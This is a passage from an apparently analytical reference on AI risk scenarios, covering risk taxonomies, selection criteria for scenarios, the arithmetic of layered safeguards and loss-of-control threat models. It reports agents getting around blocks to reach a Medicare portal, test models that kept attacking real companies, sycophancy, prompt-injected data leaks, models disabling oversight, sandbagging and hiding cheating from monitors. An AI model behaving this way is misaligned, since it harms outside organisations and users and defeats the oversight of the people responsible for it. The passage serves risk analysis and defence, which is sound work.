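A single label leaves out a lot. Chin describes each risk on seven dimensions instead, and the bank failure might look like this.

| Dimension | The options | The bank failure |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Intentional or unintentional | Unintentional |
| Competency | The model succeeds at something unwanted, or fails at something wanted | Fails at something wanted |
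| Entity | Humans, AI or both | Both: agents made the change, and people had given them permission |
| Polarity | One agent, or several whose interactions cause the harm | One is enough, unless the banks' agents affect each other |
| Linearity | A direct sequence, or feedback and cascades | Direct at first, with a cascade if people rush to withdraw cash |
| Reach | The people involved, or outsiders as well | Outsiders, such as shops and patients |
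| Order | A direct effect, or a later consequence of one | Direct, though people may later stop trusting cards |

The dimensions help us find scenarios that nobody has written. Chin describes CBRN risk as intentional, with a competent model and a human cause. If we change "intentional" to "unintentional" and let the model fail, we get the vaccine researcher who follows bad advice about containment. If we change only the intent, we get a less obvious case, in which a model's advice is so good that a small laboratory takes on work it isn't equipped to do safely.

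A company would not need a scenario for every combination of options, because some make little sense. Changing one dimension of a familiar misuse scenario is an easy way to start.

The MIT AI Risk Repository sorts risks by cause on a much larger scale. In the latest published count, *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, and 1,480 of those risks had enough information to be sorted by cause. Of these, AI systems caused 42% and humans 38%, while the rest were unclear or came from people and AI acting together. On intent, 35% were intentional, 35% were unintentional, and about 30% had no clear answer.

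Slattery and colleagues use "intentional" to cover more than misuse. It includes any expected result of pursuing a goal, even when the goal is an AI system's. If a model deceives its users to avoid being shut down, the deception could count as intentional although no person wanted it.

Roughly 500 of the risks in the repository (35%) are unintentional, so if company scenarios mostly describe attackers, a shortage of published alternatives is probably not the reason. But only 7% of the frameworks cover risks from several AI agents interacting, and the average framework covers 8 of the repository's 24 more specific types of risk. The percentages show only how often people have written about a risk. Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe the risks are.

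Separating the harm from its sources also helps. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) reviews 86 papers and lists 13 categories of large-scale risk, including risks to democracy, the economy and the environment, with a separate list of 50 sources. The bank failure would belong under the economy, and its sources would include "algorithmic monoculture" (many organisations relying on the same model) and dependency on one provider.

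A company could work through the sources of risk and ask what else each might lead to. For example, monoculture might also affect hospitals or courts. However, the lists are a first version from a rapid review, and Uuk and colleagues did not judge whether any of the risks were plausible.

### Which scenarios to include

All these schemes can produce more scenarios than anyone has time to write, and none of them is designed to decide which ones to keep. The following test is a synthesis for this reference, not an established standard. A scenario belongs on the list if it meets five conditions:

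1. The harm is severe enough.
2. The AI system makes a material difference to it.
3. Someone can state the pathway from hazard to harm.
4. Another scenario does not already cover it.
5. Someone could act on it.

**Severity.** A company has limited time and should spend it on serious harm, but it is hard to decide where to set the threshold. DeepMind's threshold excludes nearly all mistakes, and the single-incident rule in California and New York leaves out harm that builds up slowly. It seems better to add up the harm from the same cause over a fixed period, such as a year, and to choose the threshold before looking at the scenarios. A company that chooses it afterwards may be tempted to set it high enough to exclude the harm it least wants to investigate.

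The **material difference** condition excludes cases in which AI is present but doesn't materially change the expected harm, such as a burglary where the burglar asked a chatbot for directions. The baseline for comparison is the harm to expect if nobody used the AI system. Hoffmann similarly requires a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm.

But requiring a direct link is too strict for structural harm. In the nuclear example, AI raises the risk of war even if the missiles contain no AI and the people who launch them don't use it. Looking at one system at a time can also mislead. If every bank would otherwise have bought a rival model with the same flaw, removing the first model would not prevent the harm, and neither developer appears responsible. The condition should therefore apply to AI use across the sector as well as to individual systems.

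A scenario should state the steps that lead to harm, because until someone writes them down, nobody can test them or decide where to put a safeguard. Chin complains that people mostly describe catastrophic AI risks in vague terms. But Uuk and colleagues found that large-scale risks rarely have a single source and tend to build up gradually, more like climate change than a sudden event. Applying this condition strictly would therefore favour sudden harms, such as explosions and outages, over gradual ones, such as a slow loss of skills.

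A rough pathway should be enough if the writer marks the uncertain steps. If even a rough one is impossible, the writer should still keep the concern, perhaps on a separate list for research.

**Scenarios should not duplicate each other.** Otherwise, the same outage could appear ten times under different names. But two scenarios can end in the same harm and need different safeguards, as a terrorist's release of a virus and the vaccine researcher's accident do. Shah and colleagues group risks by which safeguards work against them, and the same idea works here. The report needs only one of two scenarios if the same safeguards would stop both at about the same point.

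**Someone could act.** A scenario should help somebody make a decision. This condition is the easiest to abuse, because a developer can say that unemployment or bank regulation is somebody else's job. "Someone" should therefore include customers, regulators and governments, and the scenario should name who could do what. The condition then excludes very little, since a developer can nearly always delay a release or limit who uses a model, but it is still worth keeping because the writer has to look for an action to meet it.

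### Four hard cases

One failure mode is a careless user. Suppose an engineer at one of the banks has to approve every change an agent makes. She gets tired of being woken at night and sets the system to approve everything automatically. The agent installs a faulty change, and payments stop.

She did not want to cause harm, so this is not misuse in the usual sense, but "accident" seems too lenient. One commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" means existential risk) places negligent but unintended events between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, the DeepMind paper's lead author, comments there that people do blame companies for accidents, as they blamed Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes. Hoffmann likewise describes intent as a spectrum, with negligence and recklessness in the middle.

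The test avoids this argument because none of its conditions depends on blame. The harm is serious, the agent caused it, and the steps are clear. The only doubt is whether the case duplicates the original bank scenario, which also ends with a faulty change. Requiring an engineer's approval might prevent the original failure, but it wouldn't help here because the engineer has switched off the approval step. The bank would have to make approval impossible to skip, so the case deserves its own scenario.

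The vaccine researcher's accident in a lawful laboratory easily meets the severity criterion, and the pathway to harm has only a few steps. It is harder to show that the model made a material difference, because laboratories had accidents before AI. We should compare its advice with what she would otherwise have relied on, such as the manual or a biosafety officer. The model made a difference if it replaced a reliable source with an unreliable one, but if she would otherwise have guessed, its advice might even have lowered the risk on average.

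Existing CBRN scenarios do not cover a well-meaning researcher who relies on a model's wrong answer about containment if the safeguards in those scenarios are all designed to detect malicious people. Her laboratory could require a second opinion on containment, and the developer could test how often the model answers such questions wrongly. The scenario belongs on the list, with a note that the size of the AI system's contribution is uncertain.

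**Planted instructions.** A company's agent reads incoming email and can open customer files. An outsider sends a message with hidden text that tells the agent to forward those files, and it does. Neither the user nor the developer intended harm. This case does not quite fit Shah and colleagues' definition of misuse, which requires the *user* to instruct the system to cause harm. Hoffmann's category of attacks on AI systems fits better because the attacker is the one who intends harm.

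The scenario belongs in a misuse analysis because a person deliberately used the agent to cause harm. The company should check that its misuse analysis includes the scenario, since an analysis limited to malicious customers would leave it out.

A very similar failure can happen without an attacker. Suppose the agent opens an old office checklist that includes the line "delete the originals after copying", treats the line as an instruction and deletes the customer files. Limits on what the agent can delete might help here but would not stop it from forwarding files, so the checklist case warrants a separate scenario.

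On 18 June 2026, OpenAI was testing an internal model by having it look for information on public spending on medicines. One source was a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. According to Diario TI's *Un agente de OpenAI accedió sin autorización a un portal de Medicare* (2026), the portal repeatedly blocked the model's requests, and the model tried other methods until it reached areas closed to the public.

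TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that the agent opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August and told the Australian agency on 10 September, by email to a public mailbox. The portal held aggregate statistics and was separate from the systems that handle claims and payments. The government has found no evidence that the agent saw personal data, though its investigation continues.

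OpenAI said that "our models took actions we did not intend" in a statement quoted in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). If we accept the statement, the incident was not misuse, but other schemes classify it differently from one another. Hoffmann's would probably make it an AI failure, since the developer did not expect the behaviour. On Chin's competency dimension, the agent seems to have succeeded at something unwanted. Shah and colleagues would call it misalignment if the agent knew, in their broad sense of knowing, that OpenAI did not want it to get around the blocks, and a mistake if the agent did not know this.

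The actual breach may not have been severe enough to include. A useful scenario would keep the agent's behaviour but change the target, for example to a system that pays benefits. A human hacker might have exploited the same weakness, but the agent made a material difference because no person was trying to get in. The public does not know exactly how the agent got in, but the rough pathway is clear. The agent was given a task, met a refusal and found a way around it, and it was a long time before anyone told the victim.

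A scenario about criminal hackers would not cover this breach, because OpenAI was running the model itself and had no customer to vet. OpenAI could keep test agents away from live websites or stop them after repeated refusals. Australia could improve its monitoring, and its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the investigation would examine why government systems had not detected the breach. A scenario based on this breach, but with a more serious target, meets all five conditions.

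### Whose intent?

In each of these cases, the question "was it intentional?" has several answers.

| Case | User | Developer | Third party | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless user | Wanted fewer interruptions | Wanted no harm | None | Installed a faulty change |
| Laboratory accident | Wanted a vaccine | Wanted no harm | None | Gave a confident wrong answer |
| Planted instructions | Wanted help with email | Wanted no harm | Wanted the files | Followed text in a message |
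| Medicare portal | OpenAI, which wanted to test the model | Also OpenAI | None | Got around blocks to finish its task |

The last column is the most difficult. The Medicare agent may have entered the closed areas as an expected result of pursuing its task. If so, the breach would count in the MIT repository as "intentional" on the part of an AI system, though OpenAI could still truthfully say that it did not intend the breach. Neither description requires deciding whether a model can intend things as a person does.

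A scenario writer can avoid much of the confusion by recording what each party wanted instead of choosing one label for the whole event. Hoffmann separates harm by design from misuse for a similar reason, since the right remedy depends on who intends the harm. For example, checking the email user's identity would not help, because the person who wanted the files never had an account.

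## Errors and safeguards that fail without an attacker

When a single AI system causes an accident, it has usually made an error that safeguards failed to stop.

### The two halves of an accident

The *initiating error* can be a false output, a wrong action or a misread instruction. The vaccine researcher received a false output about containment, and the banks' agents took a wrong action when they installed the faulty change. The agent that deleted customer files because of a line in an old checklist misread an instruction.

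Most errors do little harm because a person or a program catches them, so the amount of harm depends on the safeguards as much as on the model. Suppose a bank's AI agents make 1,000 faulty changes a year and a check catches 99% of them, so 10 get through. The bank then buys a better model that makes only 100 faulty changes a year, and drops the check because the new model seems so reliable. All 100 now get through, which is ten times as many as before.

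Safeguards can fail without anyone trying to defeat them. Someone may configure a safeguard wrongly, install it in one environment and forget another, or switch it off for a test. It may weaken during a long conversation, or pass its tests because they covered the wrong cases. A human reviewer may have stopped checking. When no attacker is looking for these gaps, they show up only if an error happens to occur where the safeguard is missing or weak, so they can go unnoticed for months.

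### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour can endanger people's mental health, but did not say how many people it had harmed.

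The error began in training. OpenAI trains its models partly with reward signals, which are scores that make some kinds of response more likely and others less likely. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

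OpenAI ran several checks before the launch. The results of its automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and a model that flatters a lonely person would easily pass them. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of users on the old version, and the users with the update seemed to like it.

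Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model "felt" slightly off, so the human check partly worked. But the company trusted the good numbers over the testers' impressions and launched the model.

The training and the A/B test also shared a weakness that OpenAI does not mention. Both used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If people tend to approve of flattery, training on their ratings produces more of it, and a test that counts their ratings then shows an improvement. The A/B test also measured side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model, but flattery could easily raise those too.

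OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch. The new tests should catch sycophancy if it recurs, but they may miss faults nobody has thought of. OpenAI's existing tests later missed unwanted behavior in an internal model designed to work by itself for very long periods. Few people had access and OpenAI was monitoring them, so it could pause access, write new tests based on what it had seen, and strengthen the safeguards before restoring access. A small, monitored release can reveal faults that nobody predicted.

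### Safeguards that weaken with use

ChatGPT has several layers of protection for people in distress. OpenAI trains the model to respond supportively when someone mentions suicide and to suggest a crisis line. Separate programs called classifiers look for responses that break the rules and block them.

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on 26 August, that the model's safety training and the classifiers both sometimes fail. The safety training can weaken as a conversation gets longer. The model may correctly suggest a crisis line at the first mention of suicide, but give an answer that the safeguards should prevent after many messages over a long period. The classifiers had let through some content because they underestimated how serious it was. OpenAI published the statement after what it called "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT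 during acute crises.

Short conversations are more common than long ones, so a test on typical conversations would overstate how well the safeguard works for someone who talks to ChatGPT all night, and who may need it most. OpenAI does not say whether the classifiers tend to fail in the same conversations as the model, so we cannot judge how much protection the two layers give together.

OpenAI has since reported that an updated version of GPT-5 is more than 95% reliable in long and difficult conversations, according to The Decoder. This is the company's own measurement, and it still allows for a failure rate of almost 1 in 20. In May 2026, OpenAI announced further changes to help the model notice risk that emerges over time (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026).

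Human reviewers can also become less reliable, and good automatic checks may make this worse. Suppose the agents at all the banks propose 100,000 changes a year, of which 1,000 are faulty. Two automatic checks each catch 99 in every 100 faulty changes, and their errors are independent. The engineers who give final approval will see, on average, one faulty change every ten years, among about 99,000 good ones each year. They would probably no longer be reading carefully when it arrived. The banks could test this by adding deliberately faulty changes to the queue, blocking their installation, and counting how many the engineers reject.

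### Security tests that reached real companies

In 2026, AI models from several companies broke into the systems of real organisations during tests that should have stayed inside a simulation. The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model tries to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The firm Irregular provided the test environments.

Anthropic was the first of Irregular's customers to disclose such breaches, on 30 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, the earliest in April. Anthropic had told its Claude models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The models treated the real systems they came across as part of the exercise.

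In the most serious incident, a model obtained passwords and other credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real organisation's data. In another, a model published a harmful software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company. The third model broke into a company's application but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

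Anthropic found these incidents only because it reviewed 141,006 past test runs after OpenAI disclosed a separate breach of the AI platform Hugging Face. Six runs, about 1 in 23,500, were involved. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

Other companies then reported similar incidents. OpenAI disclosed one on 4 August and Meta another the next day (Hamit, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*). Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). We can't simply add up the victims, because some of the models attacked the same website. Irregular had invented a company name for one exercise without realising that it matched a real domain.

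Several safeguards were missing at once in Anthropic's tests:

- The network was open when it should have been closed.
- Anthropic had deliberately left off the classifiers and monitoring that it uses for public versions of its models, since it wanted to measure what the models could do without them.
- Nobody was watching the test logs in real time.

Anthropic believes that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the attacks. The company had thought it safe to leave them off as long as the environment was sealed, so the mistake about the network also removed the justification for that decision.

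Live monitoring would have been difficult. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the models in these tests are supposed to behave like hackers, so ordinary monitoring tools flag most of their legitimate activity. The real attacks occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the firm's advanced simulations, often hundreds of steps in. This low rate is weak evidence that the environment was well sealed, since internet access was available and the models usually stayed inside because they found what they needed there.

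The models' own training was the last remaining safeguard, and it gave mixed results. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the target was real in all four of its runs but continued anyway. Claude Mythos 5, which published the software package, noted in its written reasoning that doing so on the real internet would be wrong, then wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. Anthropic's newest model stopped, as did Google's, according to Sabin. Anthropic's false statement about internet access probably weakened this safeguard by giving the models a reason to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet.

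How far these incidents were accidents is disputable. In July, Anthropic judged them to be closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, but it later wrote that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present", and it added a test that deliberately reproduces a misconfigured exercise. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the internet, although the testers had given it access on purpose. The open network explains how the models in Irregular's tests reached real companies, but it does not fully explain why some of them kept going.

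The number of companies involved is also misleading. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that four companies losing control of four models would be evidence about the models, whereas one badly configured test environment is better evidence of how the companies manage a supplier. Irregular supports this reading and traces the problem to a single exercise, though Anthropic describes three different ones. Irregular's chief executive later said that the isolation controls had not been in place for the tests, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*. The four companies' precautions therefore did not amount to four separate protections against such a breach.

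### The arithmetic of layered safeguards

Engineers use the term *common-cause failure* when one cause defeats several safeguards or systems at once.

Suppose the banks put three safeguards between their agents and the live payment software. They test each change on a copy of the software, have a second AI agent review it, and require an engineer's approval. Each safeguard misses 1 faulty change in 100. If the three fail independently, the chance that all of them miss the same faulty change is

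0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or one in a million.

Now suppose that 10% of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause that defeats all three. The chance of a shared failure is 10% of 1 in 100, which is 1 in 1,000. The remaining failures are still independent, so we add them separately. If p is the failure rate of each safeguard and β is the proportion of failures with a shared cause, the chance that all three fail is

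βp + ((1 − β)p)³ = 0.001 + 0.009³ ≈ 0.001.

The second term is less than one in a million, so almost all the risk comes from the shared cause. Three independent safeguards would reduce the risk by a factor of 10,000 compared with a single safeguard, but these three reduce it only by a factor of 10. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would barely help, since the shared cause would defeat it too.

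The table applies the formula to the banks' 1,000 faulty changes a year.

| Failures with a shared cause | Chance that all three safeguards fail | Faulty changes that reach customers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | One in 1,000 years |
| 0.01% | About 1 in 500,000 | One in 500 years |
| 1% | About 1 in 10,000 | One in 10 years |
| 10% | About 1 in 1,000 | One a year |

In the second row, only one failure in 10,000 has a shared cause, yet the risk is already twice what multiplying the three numbers gives. A claimed risk of one in a million therefore assumes that the failures are almost entirely independent, and people who do the multiplication often don't notice that they are assuming this.

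The last column gives averages, and real failures would probably be less evenly spaced. If somebody breaks a setting that all three safeguards depend on, it stays broken until somebody fixes it. The banks might have nine years without a faulty change and then ten in one week. A long period without accidents is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

The formula is also a simplification because a shared cause may defeat only two of the three safeguards, or slightly weaken all three. The 10% is an illustrative assumption, not a measured value for AI systems.

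### Where shared causes come from

Errors can go undetected when the same model does the work and checks it. If banks' agents write a software change that uses the wrong rounding rule for a payment system, a reviewing agent built on the same model may well make the same mistake and approve the change. Running the model a second time can still catch slips that vary from one attempt to the next, but it is less likely to correct an error the model makes consistently.

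Buying the second model from another company may not solve this. Two models can learn the same false claim from the same web pages, or one company may have trained its model on the other model's answers. The engineer is also less independent than she appears if she reads only the reviewing agent's summary, because an error in the summary then defeats two of the three safeguards.

Some shared causes of failure lie outside the models. One configuration file might determine both what the agents may change and which of their actions the bank records. A mistake in that file could give the agents too much access and hide what they did with it. Safeguards can also share a supplier, as they did in Irregular's tests, or an assumption, such as Anthropic's belief that its models had no internet access. When many firms rely on one model, failures can share a cause across companies as well as within them.

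A weaker safeguard can be the better choice if it fails independently of the existing ones. Suppose a bank has a check that misses 1 faulty change in 100 and wants to add another. If it adds an equally good check that shares 10% of its failures with the first, the two together would miss about 1 faulty change in 900. If it instead adds a cruder check that misses 5 in 100 but fails independently, the two would miss only 1 in 2,000.

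A safeguard that does not have to recognise the error also helps. If the agents can update only one bank at a time and must wait a day before the next, a faulty change does limited damage even when every reviewer has approved it. The shared misunderstanding about rounding would not affect this limit, though a mistake in the configuration file still could.

### What would show that safeguards are independent

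Three safeguards can all have excellent scores when tested separately and still fail on the same cases. The banks therefore also need to give every safeguard the same faulty changes and count how often two or more miss the same one.

If the copy of the software and the reviewing agent each miss 100 of 10,000 faulty changes in a test, and they fail independently, we would expect both to miss the same change about once. If 10% of their failures have a shared cause, we would expect about 11 shared misses. A test of this size can therefore reveal a large shared weakness between two safeguards, but it cannot show directly that all three fail together only once in a million changes. To be 95% confident of that, the banks would need to test about three million faulty changes without a single joint failure.

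The test cases also have to resemble the errors agents really make. If engineers invent the faulty changes, they will probably include the kinds of fault they already know about, and the safeguards may do much better on those than on unexpected ones. Real errors from the banks' own records are more useful, especially near misses that got past one safeguard before another caught them.

Such a test will miss some shared causes. If the configuration file is correct during the test, the results don't show what happens when it is wrong. The banks would have to break things on purpose in a safe copy of the system, for example by using a wrong file or disconnecting a supplier, and see which safeguards still work. They should also trace what each safeguard depends on, including the model, data, settings, supplier and people. If two safeguards depend on the same item, nobody should multiply their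 failure rates until a test has shown what happens when that item fails.

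## Capabilities that are dangerous in combination, including loss of control

Testing a model's abilities separately can miss harms that require several abilities at once, none of which looks dangerous alone. Testing three safeguards separately has a similar drawback, because it can miss a weakness that they share.

### How ordinary features add up to a leak

Suppose an office assistant built on a general-purpose model can read the company's customer files, read text from outside the company (such as incoming email), and send messages. Most office workers can do all three.

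Together, the features allow a leak like the one in the earlier case of planted instructions, even without an attacker. For example, a supplier might forward a long email thread in which someone once asked a colleague to send everybody the full client list, and the assistant might send it.

Each of the three features can be on or off, which gives eight possible versions of the assistant. This leak can happen only in the version with all three. An evaluator who tested each feature alone and then every pair would miss it, despite having covered all the other versions. The company can prevent the leak fairly easily by removing any one feature. For example, the assistant could write messages and leave a person to send them.

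Government testers found a similar problem in a real product, ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws in the agent and at first thought that other protections would stop attackers from exploiting them. Its testers then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. An attacker would have had to combine them deliberately, but CAISI's first assessment was wrong because it considered the flaws without the hijacking.

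### Counting the combinations

Harm can depend on a model's capabilities, its propensities, and its *affordances*, which are what its surroundings let it do, for example through tools and permissions. The office leak requires all three, because the assistant must be able to find the right files, tend to follow instructions it comes across in email, and have access to the files and a way to send them. A capability test would show only that the assistant is good at finding files, a skill the company wants.

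In an appendix to the Code of Practice, the AI Office lists possible sources of systemic risk for companies to consider. It defines a source as a factor that might give rise to a risk "alone or in combination with other factors". The appendix lists 14 capabilities, such as long-term planning and tool use. It also lists 10 propensities, such as unreliability and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for legal duties or other people's protected interests. The remaining 13 items are affordances and other sources, such as access to critical infrastructure, the level of human oversight and the number of users.

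Taking one item from each list gives

14 × 10 × 13 = 1,820 combinations.

One team would need more than 140 years to test every combination of one item from each list in turn, at the 20 working days that the Code suggests for most evaluations. Many harms need several items from the same list. If a scenario can use any number of items, with at least one from each list, there are about 137 billion combinations. Most make no sense and many overlap, but nobody can find the dangerous ones by working through the lists mechanically.

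A scenario writer can make the task manageable by starting from a harm and working backwards. The method here is a suggestion, not an established procedure. If the harm is that card payments fail at several banks, only a few items seem relevant:

- two capabilities: working autonomously and using tools;
- four propensities: unreliability, false statements, misalignment with what people intended, and poor coordination with other AI systems;
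- four affordances and other sources: access to critical infrastructure, little human oversight, many business users, and the ability to run at large scale.

That leaves 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 combinations, and the writer can drop any that are impossible. If each bank runs a single agent that has no contact with other AI systems, poor coordination is impossible and 24 combinations remain. The writer should record the fact that rules out each combination, and somebody should check it. Anthropic wrongly believed that the models in its security tests had no internet access, so it would have dropped every combination that needed access.

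Evaluators should first test the dangerous combinations that need only one more permission to be complete. For example, suppose many banks use AI agents that can write and test software changes but sometimes make mistakes, and the agents lack only permission to install those changes. An engineer could grant that permission in a minute, so evaluators should test what would happen before anyone does. Combinations that need several more changes can be tested later.

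Working backwards finds only combinations that lead to a harm someone has thought of. Bengio and colleagues also warn that capabilities may interact in ways researchers do not yet understand well. The banks could catch some of the remaining problems by granting a new permission at one bank first and watching closely.

### What loss of control would require

Loss of control is the most widely discussed scenario that depends on a combination of capabilities. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The Code's definition also covers cases in which people could soon regain control of a model.

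Bengio and colleagues identify three conditions for loss of control that correspond closely to the Code's lists. The system must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to use that ability, and people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity.

The first condition involves several capabilities, which would do different jobs:

- **Getting past oversight.** The system can deceive and persuade people, infer what they believe, recognise when it is in a test, and evade or disable monitoring.
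- **Working alone.** It can make long plans, use tools and carry on when something goes wrong.
- **Staying in operation.** It can copy itself to other computers, or otherwise keep running when people try to shut it down.

Most of these capabilities are harmless or useful on their own. A good tutor infers what a pupil believes, and backup software copies data. An agent that could copy itself but not hide the copying would probably be easy to stop, and an agent that could hide but lost track of its plan after an hour would accomplish little.

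Training could accidentally give a system the propensity to escape control. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. Developers may reward something that only resembles what they want. In one experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. The system may also learn the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. A person could also direct a system to escape control, but that belongs in a misuse analysis.

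An AI system's opportunity to cause harm depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what it can reach, and what it has permission to do. An agent that manages cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks.

These conditions tend to occur together. The banks gave the new model access to payment software because it was more capable than the old one, and Bengio and colleagues expect commercial pressure to push companies to limit access less. As with safeguards that share a weakness, multiplying the separate probabilities would then give too low a figure. If each of the three conditions had a 10% chance of being met, multiplying would give 1 in 1,000, but the chance would be 1 in 100 if every sufficiently capable model also got the access it needed.

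### How close current models are

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues concluded that no current system could combine the necessary capabilities. Most of the evidence for individual capabilities came from laboratories. When told to achieve a goal "at all costs", some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. Others scored lower than usual on capability tests after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions. When models behaved like this, they typically failed in basic ways or the researchers noticed.

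The conclusion that models could not yet work alone for long periods is already out of date. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test in which models had to take over part of a well-protected simulated company network. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed. The median run lasted 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

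AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and an error in the network's set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The models also had a single narrow goal, and pursuing it for two days is much easier than staying in operation for months while people try to stop them. But these models clearly did not have the earlier problem of losing track during long tasks.

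The evidence on self-copying is older. Models that AISI tested in 2025 could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. In one laboratory study, a model copied files to new servers after researchers presented the files as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Bengio and colleagues still saw a large gap between such demonstrations and a system that could survive determined attempts to remove it.

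### Degrees of loss of control

"Loss of control" can describe anything from an agent that ignores a stop command for ten minutes to human extinction. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception and hidden goals in AI models, tries to separate these cases in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). It reviewed 130 publications, drew 12 concrete scenarios from them, and compared the scenarios by severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm once it has begun). It then proposed three degrees of loss of control.

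| Degree | Apollo's description | Would Bengio and colleagues count it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, but less than the economic damage that US agencies use to define a national-level event | No, unless regaining control is extremely costly or impossible |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage that is difficult but not impossible to contain | Yes, if regaining control is extremely costly |
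| Strict loss of control | Human extinction | Yes |

People might survive but permanently lose their influence over the future. Apollo's scale has no row for this outcome, so a scenario writer who uses the scale would need to add one. Bengio and colleagues mention the marginalisation of humanity alongside extinction, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats permanent disempowerment as a separate outcome. People could also lose influence gradually by relying on AI for more and more decisions, but Bengio and colleagues treat that as a different, "passive" kind of loss of control.

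Apollo also describes a "state of vulnerability", in which at least one advanced system has, or could obtain, everything it needs for a bounded or strict loss of control except a trigger. The trigger could be misalignment or a "pure malfunction", an error by a system with no harmful goal. Developers might create this situation by giving a system too much access, or the system might extend its own access beyond what they intended.

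Apollo thinks that methods for measuring capabilities and propensities are too immature to base rules on. It recommends that companies focus on what they can change now: where they use a system, which tools it has and what it may do with them. For the banks, this leads to the same rule as in METR's draft policy, that agents should have only the permissions they need.

### The sceptical view

Some researchers think a catastrophic loss of control is implausible. Bengio and colleagues report that these researchers argue either that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The laboratory evidence gives them some support, since a model that cheats after researchers tell it to succeed at all costs may not cheat in ordinary office work.

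Sienicki and Sienicki, though not sceptics in this sense, insist that every step from an AI failure to extinction needs its own evidence, which supports the sceptics' case. Evidence that an agent can cause a serious accident does not show that the harm would spread around the world, that nobody could stop it, or that no group of people would survive. They also note that many proposed scenarios depend on capabilities that nobody has yet demonstrated.

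Apollo's argument has the same kind of gap. Apollo considers a completely safe world highly implausible once such systems exist, because no complex technology has ever been free of unknown failure modes. That is a good reason to expect malfunctions, but most of them, even in a system with wide permissions, would probably make the system stop or produce nonsense rather than cause a disaster.

The reply to the sceptics is more convincing for bounded loss of control than for extinction. If an agent spread through hospital computers and staff needed a week to remove it, patients could die even if none of the later steps towards extinction happened. The claim that the capabilities will never arise also looks weaker now that models can work alone for two days.

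Monitoring may also be less dependable than the sceptics hope. In July 2026, AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating tried to cheat, which it defined as taking actions outside the scope of the task. The models did not reliably admit this when asked, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. Monitoring only the reasoning would therefore have missed many attempts. Cheating on a test is far from escaping human control, but two other AISI investigations that year involved much more serious behaviour.

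### Unsanctioned actions on the live internet

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine test in July 2026 in which Claude Mythos 5 used internet access that the testers had deliberately given it. Each agent had to solve a hacking challenge inside a simulated network, and AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions.

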